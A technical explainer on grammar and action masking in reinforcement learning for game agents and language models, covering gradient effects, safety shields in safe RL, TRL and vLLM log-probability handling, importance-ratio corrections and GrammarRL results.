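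A move's unmasked probability can change even when the gradient on its logit is zero, because softmax divides by a sum over all the logits. After one update with a step size of 1, the fully masked gradient lowers the unmasked probability of $a_2$ from 0.25 to about 0.23. The unmasked gradient, which sampling-only masking would apply here, lowers it to about 0.17. Full masking lowers a masked move's unmasked probability whenever it drives equal allowed logits apart, because the rising logit's exponential grows by more than the falling logits' exponentials shrink in total.

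This may explain part of the µRTS result. The agent usually had two valid units, the worker and the base, and harvesting mostly requires orders to the worker. As training raised the worker's logit above the base's, the unmasked policy would also have put more probability on valid units.

The side effect can also reduce the valid mass. In the earlier JSON string example, a lone quotation mark had a probability of 0.60, a quotation mark joined to "San" had 0.10, and blocked tokens had the other 0.30. If training favours the joined token, lowering the lone quotation mark's logit by 1 and raising the joined token's by 1, the valid mass falls from 0.70 to about 0.62.

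### Sampling-only masking when advantages sum to zero

Sampling-only masking does put a gradient on blocked tokens. Because $p(v) = q(v)\,Z$ for an allowed token, where $Z$ is the valid mass, the update with advantage $A$ splits into two parts:

$$A\,\nabla \log p(v) = A\,\nabla \log q(v) + A\,\nabla \log Z$$

The term with $q$ is the update from fully masked training. The term with $Z$ raises the valid mass when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. In the example with four moves, $\nabla \log Z$ is about $[0.08, 0.08, -0.25, 0.08]$, which is the difference between the two gradients above.

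One might expect this extra term to teach a language model the format, because every masked rollout is valid. With group-based methods such as RLOO and GRPO, it largely cancels out, just as the updates to a shared opening brace do. The following derivation is original to this text and does not come from a published paper. Let $k$ rollouts for the same prompt share a prefix $s$, and let rollout $i$, with advantage $A_i$, continue with the allowed token $v_i$. For any blocked token $b$, the derivative of $\log p(v_i \mid s)$ with respect to the logit of $b$ is $-p(b \mid s)$, whichever allowed token the sampler drew. The total push on $b$ is therefore

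$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i \left(-p(b \mid s)\right) = -p(b \mid s) \sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i = 0$$

because the advantages in the group sum to zero. The same holds for the whole $\nabla \log Z$ term. At a prefix that all rollouts share, sampling-only masking produces the same total update as full masking.

In four masked rollouts for the San Francisco weather question, two name the right city, one names San Diego and one names San Jose, so their GRPO advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. At the prefix `{"city":`, the blocked token `null` has a probability of 0.10. The correct rollouts push its logit down by 0.10 each and the incorrect ones push it up by 0.10 each, so the pushes cancel. Without a mask, the fourth rollout could have begun with `null` and received a reward of 0 for that reason. The total push on `null` would then have been −1, because the model would have been penalized directly for the format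 error, which cannot happen when the mask prevents `null` from being sampled.

The cancellation is exact only for the plain form of the update. Some versions of GRPO divide each rollout's contribution by its length, which replaces the sum of $A_i$ with the sum of $A_i / T_i$, where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in the rollout. If two correct rollouts with $A_i = 1$ have 10 tokens each and two incorrect ones with $A_i = -1$ have 20, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.1, so blocked tokens are pushed down slightly. If the correct rollouts are longer, blocked tokens are pushed up. The clipping in PPO and GRPO can also drop some rollouts from the sum once the model has changed.

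The largest exception arises after the rollouts diverge. Only the two correct rollouts contain the prefix `{"city":"San Francisco"`, and their advantages sum to 2, so the update makes the closing brace more likely and every blocked token less likely after that prefix. After `{"city":"San Diego"`, the sum is −1 and both effects reverse. Since the two contexts are so similar, shared parameters would probably cancel much of the difference.

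The µRTS agents were trained with PPO, which doesn't use groups of this kind. PPO compares each outcome with a learned estimate, and whenever the estimate is too low, the positive advantage lowers the probabilities of all the blocked squares at once. This may explain the high KL divergence. On the largest map, the valid squares together start with about 0.3 percent of the unmasked probability, so the unmasked probability of one valid square can grow several hundredfold, while its masked probability starts near one half and can at most double. Huang and Ontañón report the divergence but don't test an explanation for it.

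### Valid moves that unmasked training suppresses

Training without a mask lets an agent learn from its errors, but *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a harmful side effect. An action may be invalid in every situation the agent has seen so far but essential in one it has not reached. Each time the agent tries the action where it is invalid, the update makes it less likely. Because the network shares its parameters across situations, the action also becomes less likely where the agent will need it.

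Their proof assumes that the logit of action $a$ in state $s$ is a product $\phi(s)^\top w_a$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that describes the state, and $w_a$ is a list of weights for the action. Updates at visited states subtract multiples of their features from $w_a$. If a new state $s^*$ has similar features, its logit for $a$ falls as well. Starting from equal probabilities for $n$ actions, the probability after $T$ updates satisfies

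$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ is the total fall in that logit. Each update adds more to $K_T$ when the learning rate is higher, when the action is more harmful at the visited states, and when their features overlap more with those of $s^*$. A bonus for keeping the policy random puts a floor under the probability, but it does not prevent the decline.

Zabounidis and colleagues observed the decline in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Descending to a lower floor is valid only on a staircase and after eight kills. Without a mask, the probability of descending where it was valid dropped from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed at about 0.5 or higher. The unmasked agents recovered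 once they had visited enough staircases. Over a billion frames, the strongest type of network scored 43.9 points without a mask and 45.6 with one, so training without a mask mostly delayed learning.

Agents trained with a mask still gave descending an unmasked probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, so the valid mass in those states was at most 0.5 to 0.7. Training had taught them that descending is valuable, but not where it is invalid.

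Zabounidis and colleagues also report that agents trained with masks collapse to a return of about −0.9 in Craftax "when masks are removed". This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test replaced the true mask with one from a validity predictor that these agents had never trained. That mask could block valid actions as well as allow invalid ones, so the agents might have done better with no mask at all.

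The proposed remedy trains a validity predictor alongside the policy, using the true mask as the correct answer. The predictor judged validity correctly about 99 percent of the time, and agents using its masks achieved a return of 43.2. Training the predictor also made the network's internal features less similar between states where an action is valid and states where it is not. Agents that trained the predictor without a mask learned to judge validity equally well, so this ability came from the predictor's training signal rather than from masking.

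### Removing a safety shield

Research on safe reinforcement learning offers further tests. A shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions, such as steering into a wall. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) defines a shielded policy as the original policy with unsafe actions masked out and the remaining probabilities rescaled, which is the same formula used for masked tokens. The package in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also implements shielding as a mask, by giving the agent a list of allowed and blocked actions at every training step.

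*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents with and without their shield in a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield looked ahead from each crossing and blocked corridors with too high a risk of collision. The agents used deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and prefers the highest. Some of them also received a penalty of 100 points for each action that the shield blocked, even though they never carried it out. After training, each agent played 1,000 games in each condition:

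| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalties for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

The agents performed almost identically when tested with the shield on, but with it off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the one trained with only the strict shield. The shielded agents had all earned higher rewards during training, so the problem was not visible in their training curves.

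The cause is similar in Q-learning, although it has no softmax gradient. The ordinary shielded agent updated its estimates only for actions it carried out, so it never updated them for blocked ones. Penalties for blocked actions supplied the missing information and recovered 78 of the 172 wins. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the penalties did not recover more because they apply to moves that might lead to a collision several steps later, and this danger is harder to learn than a crash itself.

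An agent can also continue to train after the shield is gone. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, did this in six grid-based tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Their agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, over 5,000 episodes. In two of the settings, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell to zero. They counted episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks:

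| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

The agents that began with a shield ended up safer than those that never had one, the reverse of the Snake result. Unlike the Snake agents, they had thousands of episodes to learn from violations after the shield was no longer blocking unsafe actions. The gradual schedule worked best, perhaps because the agent experienced the consequences of some unsafe actions while the shield still prevented most of them. A language-model developer could copy this schedule by masking a shrinking share of the rollouts, though these experiments don't show how well that would work.

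### How language models differ

The µRTS agents started from random networks and had to discover which units could act. A language model is pretrained on large amounts of JSON and code before reinforcement learning begins, and its prompt usually includes the tool's schema. It therefore gives valid tokens high probability from the start, so a missing gradient on blocked tokens matters less. Valid-action suppression should also be weaker, because the proof assumes equal starting probabilities and states the agent has never visited, whereas a language model's pretraining data contains braces and quotation marks in many contexts. The main concern for a language model is whether training preserves its existing ability to produce valid output.

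Errors do more harm in a structured output, however. µRTS discards an invalid move and the game continues, so agents that chose a valid unit only 59 percent of the time still earned 84 percent of the full return. A JSON parser rejects the whole output after a single wrong token. At 59 percent per step, only about 3 in 100,000 outputs would get through 20 steps without an error. The Snake agents are a closer comparison, because one collision ends the game.

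Because tokens share parameters, training on the content of an answer can also shift the probability of a brace, which could help or harm. A language model computes its logits much as the proof by Zabounidis and colleagues assumes, by multiplying features of the text so far by a list of weights for each token. Under full masking, the gradient is zero at any step where the grammar allows only one token, so training on that step can't correct a harmful shift. The usual KL penalty would not correct it either if the developer computes it from masked probabilities. The trained model and the reference model both give the only allowed token a masked probability of 1, so the penalty there is zero however far their unmasked probabilities have drifted apart.

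## Masked sampling in language-model training software

The probabilities used in the update affect what a model learns from masked rollouts. Huang and Ontañón chose these probabilities deliberately for their game agents. In language-model training, the choice often results from how the inference engine and the training library exchange data, because the engine may apply a grammar while the library has no access to the mask.

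### Turning on a grammar in TRL

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, and it can use vLLM to generate rollouts. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a setting named `vllm_structured_outputs_regex`. It takes a regular expression, a compact pattern for a set of permitted strings, which vLLM enforces during sampling. The setting is off by default. For the weather tool, a developer could write:

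```
GRPOConfig(
    use_vllm=True,
    vllm_structured_outputs_regex=r'\{"city":"[^"\\]+"\}',
)
```

This pattern permits an opening brace, the field name, a colon, a string without inner quotation marks or backslashes, and a closing brace. Older Hugging Face documentation lists the same setting as `vllm_guided_decoding_regex`. The new name probably follows a change in vLLM, which removed its "guided" options in version 0.12.0. TRL now requires a later version, according to Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration*.

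The TRL setting supports fewer output formats than vLLM itself, because a regular expression can describe a flat call like this one but not JSON with unlimited nesting. It also uses one pattern for the whole training run, so a model with several tools needs a pattern that covers all their calls. If the model should reason before it answers, the pattern must also allow the reasoning text. TRL forwards other generation settings to vLLM, so it may be possible to pass a full schema, but the documentation gives no example. In August 2025, pull request 827 proposed a similar option for NeMo RL, NVIDIA's training library.

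After sampling, TRL's trainer recomputes the log-probability of every token in the finished rollouts. The documented loss contains no grammar mask, and the documentation lists no setting for passing one to the trainer. As documented, the option therefore masks tokens only during sampling.

### Whether vLLM's log-probabilities include the mask

vLLM can return the log-probability of each sampled token along with the text. Whether these values include the mask depends on the order of operations inside the engine. AWS, in the documentation for its Neuron software, explains that standard vLLM runs the model, applies the grammar mask to the logits and only then starts the sampler. The code in *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive* has the same order. An answer on vLLM's forum, in the thread *How to get probs directly*, adds that the sampler computes the log-probabilities from "raw" logits, which there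 means before temperature and similar adjustments. By that point the mask has already overwritten the blocked logits.

Based on the order of the steps, the reported values should therefore be masked log-probabilities, $\log q$, but the documentation does not guarantee this. vLLM also has a mode for reinforcement learning that returns log-probabilities after all adjustments, which would include the mask. A developer can check an installation with a pattern that allows only one token at some step. The reported log-probability of that token is 0 if the mask is included and usually below 0 if it is not.

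### Three ways to compute the ratio

PPO and GRPO divide a token's probability under the current model by its probability when the rollout was sampled. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, split the exact version of this ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_s(v)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_l(v)} \cdot \frac{\pi_l(v)}{\pi_s(v)}$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the sampler's distribution, $\pi_l$ is the training program's distribution before the update, and $\pi_\theta$ is the training program's current distribution. The factor $\pi_\theta/\pi_l$ starts at 1 and measures how far training has moved the model since sampling. The factor $\pi_l/\pi_s$ measures the disagreement between the two programs. If only the sampler applies a mask, $\pi_l/\pi_s$ equals the valid mass $Z$, apart from small numerical differences.

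Training code can treat the second factor in three ways:

| Implementation | Current probability | Old probability | Ratio at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked ratio | unmasked | unmasked, recomputed by the trainer | 1 |
| Mixed ratio | unmasked | masked, reported by the sampler | valid mass |
| Masked ratio | masked | masked | 1 |

An unmasked ratio starts at 1 even at a step where the model gave the allowed tokens almost no probability, so neither the clipping nor a log of clipped tokens would reveal the mismatch. The update is the sampling-only masking analysed for game agents, in which the gradients on blocked tokens' logits cancel out at any prefix that all rollouts in a group share.

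The mixed ratio saves computation, because the trainer can reuse the sampler's log-probabilities as the old ones. But it interacts badly with clipping. For each token with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, PPO maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

With the common clip range $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the valid mass at a step is 0.05, so the ratio starts at 0.05 and the clipped ratio is 0.8. For an advantage of 1, the minimum of 0.05 and 0.8 is the unclipped term, 0.05, so the token keeps a gradient of $0.05\,\nabla \log p(v)$, a twentieth of its usual size. For an advantage of −1, the minimum of −0.05 and −0.8 is −0.8, which is a constant, so the gradient is zero.

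The clipping rule is meant to stop updates from lowering a token's probability further once it has fallen far enough. A ratio of 0.05 looks like a twentyfold reduction, even though no update has happened yet. At such a step, the model learns a little from successful rollouts and nothing from failed ones.

As a side effect, training with the mixed ratio can teach the model some of the format. In the earlier weather example, the valid mass after the prefix `{"city":` was 0.70. With an unmasked ratio, the four pushes of 0.10 on the logit of the blocked token `null` cancelled out. With a mixed ratio, clipping removes the upward pushes and the two correct rollouts each push the logit down by 0.07, for a total of −0.14.

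This effect ends when the valid mass reaches 0.8, because the ratio is then inside the clip range, so failed rollouts count again and the pushes cancel as before. With a valid mass of 0.8 at each of 20 steps, a model sampling without the mask would produce valid output only about 1 percent of the time, so it could stop receiving this signal long before it writes the format reliably.

The masked ratio uses masked probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator, so it starts at 1, clipping works as intended, and training is fully masked. The trainer needs the mask for every position. At one bit per vocabulary token, each mask takes 16 kilobytes for a vocabulary of 128,000, and the masks for a rollout of 1,000 tokens take 16 megabytes. The trainer can avoid transferring the masks by rerunning the grammar matcher on the finished text to reproduce them.

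### How TRL weights a masked rollout

TRL keeps the two factors separate. Its clipped ratio uses only the trainer's unmasked probabilities, and equals 1 with the default of one update per batch. A separate weight, on by default, corrects for the difference between vLLM's log-probabilities and the trainer's. Hugging Face presents this correction as a remedy for numerical differences between the two programs. The default mode multiplies the token ratios over the whole rollout. If the product is above 3, TRL drops the rollout from the loss. Otherwise it multiplies the rollout's contribution by the product, with no lower limit.

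When vLLM applies a grammar and reports masked log-probabilities, this product equals the correcting weight $w(y)$, the product of the rollout's valid masses. This weight never exceeds 1, so the limit of 3 has no effect, but it can make a rollout's contribution very small. For example, a rollout with one step at a valid mass of 0.05 and 19 steps at 0.99 has a weight of about 0.04, which applies to every token in the rollout, including the city name.

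The average weight equals the rate at which the model produces valid output unaided, so a model that does this once in a thousand attempts has an average weight of 0.001, and its gradients shrink accordingly. TRL's default optimizer, AdamW, rescales small gradients and would compensate for much of a uniform reduction. But when one rollout in a group has a hundred times the weight of another, that rollout dominates the update, and AdamW can't correct for this.

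The weights also change what the model learns about the format. Because they differ between rollouts, the changes to a blocked token's logit may no longer cancel. Suppose the two correct weather calls each have a weight of 0.6 and the two incorrect ones each have a weight of 0.3. Each correct call lowers the logit of `null` by 0.06 and each incorrect one raises it by 0.03, so the total change is −0.06. If the weights were swapped, the total would be +0.06, and `null` would become more likely.

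A short calculation gives the average effect. Let $V$ be the unaided validity, $R_L$ the average reward under the conditional distribution and $R_q$ the average reward of masked rollouts. With a baseline from the other rollouts, as in RLOO, the average weighted update is

$$\sum_{y \in L} p(y)\left(r(y) - R_q\right)\nabla \log p(y) = V\,\nabla R_L + (R_L - R_q)\,\nabla V$$

The first term improves the content of valid outputs. The second raises the unaided validity if $R_L$ is above $R_q$ and lowers it if $R_L$ is below. In training without a mask, where an invalid output gets a reward of 0, the corresponding factor on $\nabla V$ is $R_L$. With $R_L = 0.6$ and $R_q = 0.5$, the factor is 0.1 with masked rollouts and 0.6 without a mask. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which rescales these numbers. The formula is derived from TRL's documented defaults and vLLM's probable behaviour,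 not measured in a training run.

TRL also has modes that weight each token separately. At a shared prefix, these modes give every rollout the same weight, equal to the total probability the model assigns to tokens the grammar allows there, so the pushes on blocked tokens again cancel. A developer who switches modes to reduce noise would also change how the model learns the format.

A developer can estimate the unaided validity during training by averaging the same weights before any cap is applied. This takes little extra computation because the trainer already computes the weights. TRL's current sampling defaults suit this purpose because they set the temperature to 1 and exclude no tokens by probability. Numerical differences between the programs still affect the estimate, so a periodic test with the mask off is better evidence.

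### Systems that reapply the sampler's restrictions

*Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (VUI Labs Research, 2026) documents a case of the masked ratio in a text-to-speech model. The model generates a grid of audio tokens, with 25 frames per second of speech and eight tokens per frame. It starts from an empty grid and fills it in over 32 rounds, choosing many tokens in parallel in each round.

For reinforcement learning, the developers record which positions the model filled in each round and which tokens it chose. The trainer then replays these decisions to compute the GRPO ratio. Both sampling and replay use the token probabilities after the decoder's validity constraints and other adjustments, such as temperature and a limit to the most likely tokens. The *Technical Report* explains that a ratio computed from the unadjusted distribution need not match the distribution that generated the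 speech. The reward ranks each group of recordings by how accurately a speech recognizer transcribes them and breaks ties by similarity to the reference voice.

These validity constraints keep the model within its audio vocabulary, which is much simpler than enforcing a grammar with nested brackets. Luna-TTS uses the same constraints when it generates speech for users, so it did not need to be trained to produce valid output without them. When a system always runs with the mask on, the masked ratio trains the same distribution that the system samples from for users.

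Masks can also come from ordinary sampling settings. Earlier TRL documentation from Hugging Face lists a default that limited sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. Top-p sampling instead keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was reportedly trained by storing the mask of tokens that top-p sampling excluded and applying it again in the update. The trainer can reconstruct a grammar mask from the text alone, but not a top-p mask, because that depends on the model's own probabilities.

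TRL offers another safeguard, off by default, that discards rollouts with a negative advantage when the KL divergence is too high. Hugging Face attributes it to the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper. If a developer measured that divergence against masked sampling probabilities, a low valid mass could trigger the safeguard. The trainer would then drop failed rollouts but keep successful ones with an equally low valid mass, the same imbalance that clipping creates with a mixed ratio.

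### Corrections for numerical mismatch

Most research on disagreement between sampler and trainer concerns rounding errors and other numerical differences. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny difference can change which ones the model uses. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several corrections on three such models. They trained the models without a grammar on grade-school mathematics problems and measured accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

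Each correction multiplies a token's gradient by a weight based on $k = p/q$, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. The accuracies below are averages for the smallest of the three, Qwen1.5-MoE, which scored 28.93 percent before reinforcement learning. The third column applies each rule to a hypothetical case with a grammar, a required brace with an unmasked probability of 0.05 and a masked probability of 1, so $k = 0.05$:

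| Correction | Weight | Weight for the brace | Accuracy without a grammar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 30.99 |
| Exact ratio | $k$ | 0.05 | 32.48 |
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | $k$, at most 2 | 0.05 | 31.40 |
| IcePop | $k$ within a fixed interval, otherwise 0 | 0 if the interval starts above 0.05 | 34.18 |
| Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) | $k$, at most $1 + 2.3(1-p)$ | 0.05 | 34.78 |
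| CIS with a lower limit | as CIS, at least $(1+p)/2$ | 0.525 | 6.01 |

Yu and colleagues propose CIS, whose cap is tighter for tokens to which the model assigns high probability, because the same numerical disturbance changes their ratio less. CIS had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over IcePop on this model was only 0.6 points, about as large as IcePop's variation between training runs.

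The caps limit rare, very large ratios. In the trained Qwen1.5-MoE, tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance in the ratios. Under a grammar mask, however, $q$ is at least as large as $p$ for every allowed token, so the ratio is at most 1 and no upper cap takes effect. The exact ratio, TIS and CIS therefore all give the brace the same weight of 0.05.

A lower limit on the weights, as in the last row, would let the model learn more from steps with a low valid mass. In the experiment, this limit cut accuracy to 6.01 percent, far below that of the untrained model. The small ratios there came from numerical errors, so the collapse may not occur with masks, but a lower limit needs testing before anyone relies on it. IcePop instead gives no weight to tokens below its interval, which would remove the steps with the lowest valid mass.

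In practice, training with a grammar produces both kinds of mismatch, and the mask can hide the numerical kind. Suppose a rollout's valid masses multiply to 0.01, and numerical errors inflate its ratio by a factor of 50. The factor of 50 alone would exceed TRL's limit of 3, but the combined ratio is 0.5, so the rollout stays in the update with 50 times its proper weight. Reapplying the mask in the trainer avoids this by removing the valid mass from the comparison, so the corrections act only on the numerical differences they were designed for.

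*TRIAGE* adds that the direction of an update matters as well as the size of the mismatch. If the trainer gives a token less probability than the sampler did, a negative advantage widens the gap by lowering that probability further, while a positive advantage narrows it. Li, Zhang and colleagues observed this in training with 4-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. On a model with 4 billion parameters, they compared updates that widened these gaps with updates that widened gaps in the opposite direction. The ratio of the first to the second, weighted by the size of the advantage, rose from 1.02 initially to 2.32 shortly before training collapsed, when at least 83 percent of tokens still showed almost no mismatch.

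Masking only during sampling can only raise the probability of an allowed token, so every gap is negative or zero, apart from numerical errors. Every failed rollout therefore pushes towards a wider gap, which here means a lower valid mass, and every successful one pushes towards a narrower gap. *TRIAGE* weakens the widening updates in the affected parts of failed rollouts. Later in training, it also adds a term to successful rollouts that raises the trainer's probability for tokens in segments with a large negative gap. With these changes, 4-bit training stayed stable and reached accuracy comparable to full precision, with up to 2.3 times the sampling speed. If applied to masked rollouts, the added term would directly raise the probability of the required format, but the experiments tested it only on errors from low-precision arithmetic.

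## GrammarRL: training on outputs that are always valid

Researchers combined grammar checks with reinforcement learning well before today's language models. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) trained a small network to write programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a character walks around a grid and moves markers. The network received five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after the target program ran, and had to write a program that fit all five. A sixth, hidden pair tested whether the program generalized.

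### Karel programs and a learned mask

Many programs can fit the same five pairs, but supervised training favours the one in the dataset and penalizes the rest. Bunel and colleagues therefore continued training with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 to any program that solved all six pairs. Plain REINFORCE lowered the share of test problems solved from 71.9 to 68.4 percent. Training instead on the 64 most probable programs from a beam search raised the share to 75.7 percent, and a version that also encouraged varied candidates and fast programs reached 77.1 percent.

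To rule out invalid programs, they wrote a syntax checker that masks every token Karel's syntax doesn't allow. The mask is part of the network, which amounts to fully masked training. For languages without a checker, they used a second, small network to learn the mask. It reads the program so far, but not the grids, and subtracts a penalty from the logit of each token that looks invalid. They trained both networks together, with an extra loss term that discourages penalties on tokens from known valid programs.

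Bunel and colleagues compared these versions after supervised training only. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Syntax model | 1 million training programs | 10,000 training programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 12.6 |
| None, larger network | 73.7 | 13.1 |
| Handwritten checker | 72.1 | 9.8 |
| Learned mask | 69.4 | 17.0 |

The checker hardly mattered with plenty of data, because the network could learn the syntax from examples. When data was scarce, the learned mask helped most, perhaps because it also discouraged valid but unusual programs. Judging by the paper's labels, its reinforcement-learning results seem to come from networks without a checker, but the example commands that Bunel published with the code turn on the handwritten checker for reinforcement learning. Either way, the paper doesn't compare reinforcement learning with and without the mask.

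Bunel and colleagues took the supervised network trained with the learned mask and decoded again without it. The share of valid programs among its top choices fell from 100 percent to 0. Even among its 100 most probable programs for each problem, only 0.04 percent were valid. By contrast, the network trained with no syntax model must have written valid code at least 71.9 percent of the time, since a program has to parse before it can solve anything. This kind of network could therefore learn the syntax, but did not when a second network suppressed the invalid tokens.

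That is the most extreme dependence on a mask in this literature, though the model was trained with supervised learning from random parameters and was not a pretrained language model.

### How GrammarRL trains a model

*GrammarRL* applies reinforcement learning under a grammar to pretrained Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The goal is to improve the content of masked outputs without labelled answers or a search each time the model is used. The researchers argue that comparing valid outputs with invalid ones gives a weak signal when most samples are invalid, so they compare valid outputs only with each other.

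One example of the kind of error they want to remove comes from translating English into glosses, which are written labels for signs in a sign language. The 1B model starts with the token "THE", which has a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allows only glosses that begin with those letters, and the model completes THEREFORE-DESC with tokens it gave almost no probability. The error has the same cause as the wrong date in the earlier example.

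Training needs inputs but no correct outputs. The trained model $\pi_\theta$ starts out identical to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training changes only its LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters. For each input $x$, the trained model samples three outputs under the mask. A beam search of width 3, also under the mask, contributes its best output as a fourth candidate. This candidate affects the update only through its reward relative to the others, not as a target to imitate. The masks come from the framework presented in *GRAMMAR-LLM* (Tuccio, Bulla et al., 2025).

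The frozen model then scores each candidate $y$ in two directions. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output's $T$ tokens, given the input:

$$R_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{T}$$

For the reverse reward, a prompt $\tau(y)$ presents the output and asks for the original input. The reward is the average log-probability of the input's $n$ tokens:

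$$R_{\text{reverse}}(x,y) = \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid \tau(y))}{n}$$

An output that has dropped half of the sentence makes that sentence harder to reconstruct, so its reverse reward is low. The total reward mixes the two:

$$r(x,y) = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R_{\text{direct}}(x,y)}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}} + \lambda\,\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}(x,y)}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}$$

The default for $\lambda$ is 0.5. The constants $\sigma$ are the typical spread of each reward within a group of candidates, which the researchers measured on 100 unlabelled inputs before training. For the 1B model on one task, the direct reward had a spread of 0.53 and the reverse reward only 0.027, so without scaling the direct reward would have dominated.

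The advantage $A_i$ comes from RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other three candidates. Suppose the four rewards are −1, −2, −2 and −3. The advantages are then 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[-A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) + \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where the term with $\beta = 0.02$ is a penalty for drifting from the frozen model.

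GrammarRL uses unmasked probabilities throughout its rewards and loss, so this is sampling-only masking. The researchers chose it deliberately, because an output that contains very improbable tokens can still have a high masked probability. For instance, where the grammar allows only one way to complete THEREFORE-DESC, the remaining tokens have a masked log-probability of 0 and don't lower the output's masked probability. Their unmasked log-probabilities are very low, which lowers the direct reward.

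The relation between masked and unmasked probabilities makes this more precise. With $q_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen model's masked distribution and $Z_t$ for its valid mass at step $t$,

$$R_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log Z_t$$

The second sum is highest for outputs that the frozen model could have generated with little need for the mask. So although GrammarRL has no format reward, its direct reward favors these outputs.

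### Results with the grammar on

The researchers tested three tasks. Gloss is the sign-language translation task. It has 16,120 permitted glosses and is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In WoS, the model reads a scientific abstract from Web of Science and writes a JSON object with its domain and area. In CoNLL, it writes a JSON object with the people, organizations, locations and other names in a sentence. WoS and CoNLL are scored with versions of F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it found.

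Each prompt describes the output and contains between 1 and 20 worked examples. Training took 1,000 steps on 2,000 to 4,000 inputs, or between 5 and 18 hours on a single H100 GPU. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100. Apart from the beam-search rows, all of them come from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable allowed token at each step:

| Model | Training and decoding | Gloss | WoS | CoNLL |
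|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Frozen, greedy | 34.2 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
| 1B | Frozen, beam search | 39.0 | 38.5 | 59.0 |
| 1B | Direct reward only | 45.6 | 28.8 | 59.7 |
| 1B | Reverse reward only | 55.4 | 30.9 | 54.8 |
| 1B | Both rewards | 57.0 | 39.4 | 57.8 |
| 3B | Frozen, greedy | 62.8 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| 3B | Frozen, beam search | 66.3 | 45.7 | 81.9 |
| 3B | Direct reward only | 64.8 | 43.7 | 78.7 |
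| 3B | Reverse reward only | 68.5 | 52.6 | 77.3 |
| 3B | Both rewards | 68.6 | 49.2 | 81.2 |
| 8B | Frozen, greedy | 61.1 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| 8B | Frozen, beam search | 63.2 | 51.2 | 85.7 |
| 8B | Direct reward only | 68.1 | 51.3 | 86.1 |
| 8B | Reverse reward only | 74.4 | 62.2 | 59.7 |
| 8B | Both rewards | 75.4 | 56.0 | 78.7 |

With both rewards, the trained model beat greedy decoding of the frozen model in all nine comparisons, by 9.8 points on average. It also beat beam search with the frozen model on Gloss and WoS at every size, using about a third of the computation per output. Beam search did better on CoNLL. The researchers call this gap slight, which is fair for the two smaller models, but the trained 8B model trailed by 7 points.

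Beam search on the trained model added only 1.4 to 2.3 points on CoNLL and lowered every Gloss score, possibly because the trained model already avoids the poor starts to an output that beam search would have corrected.

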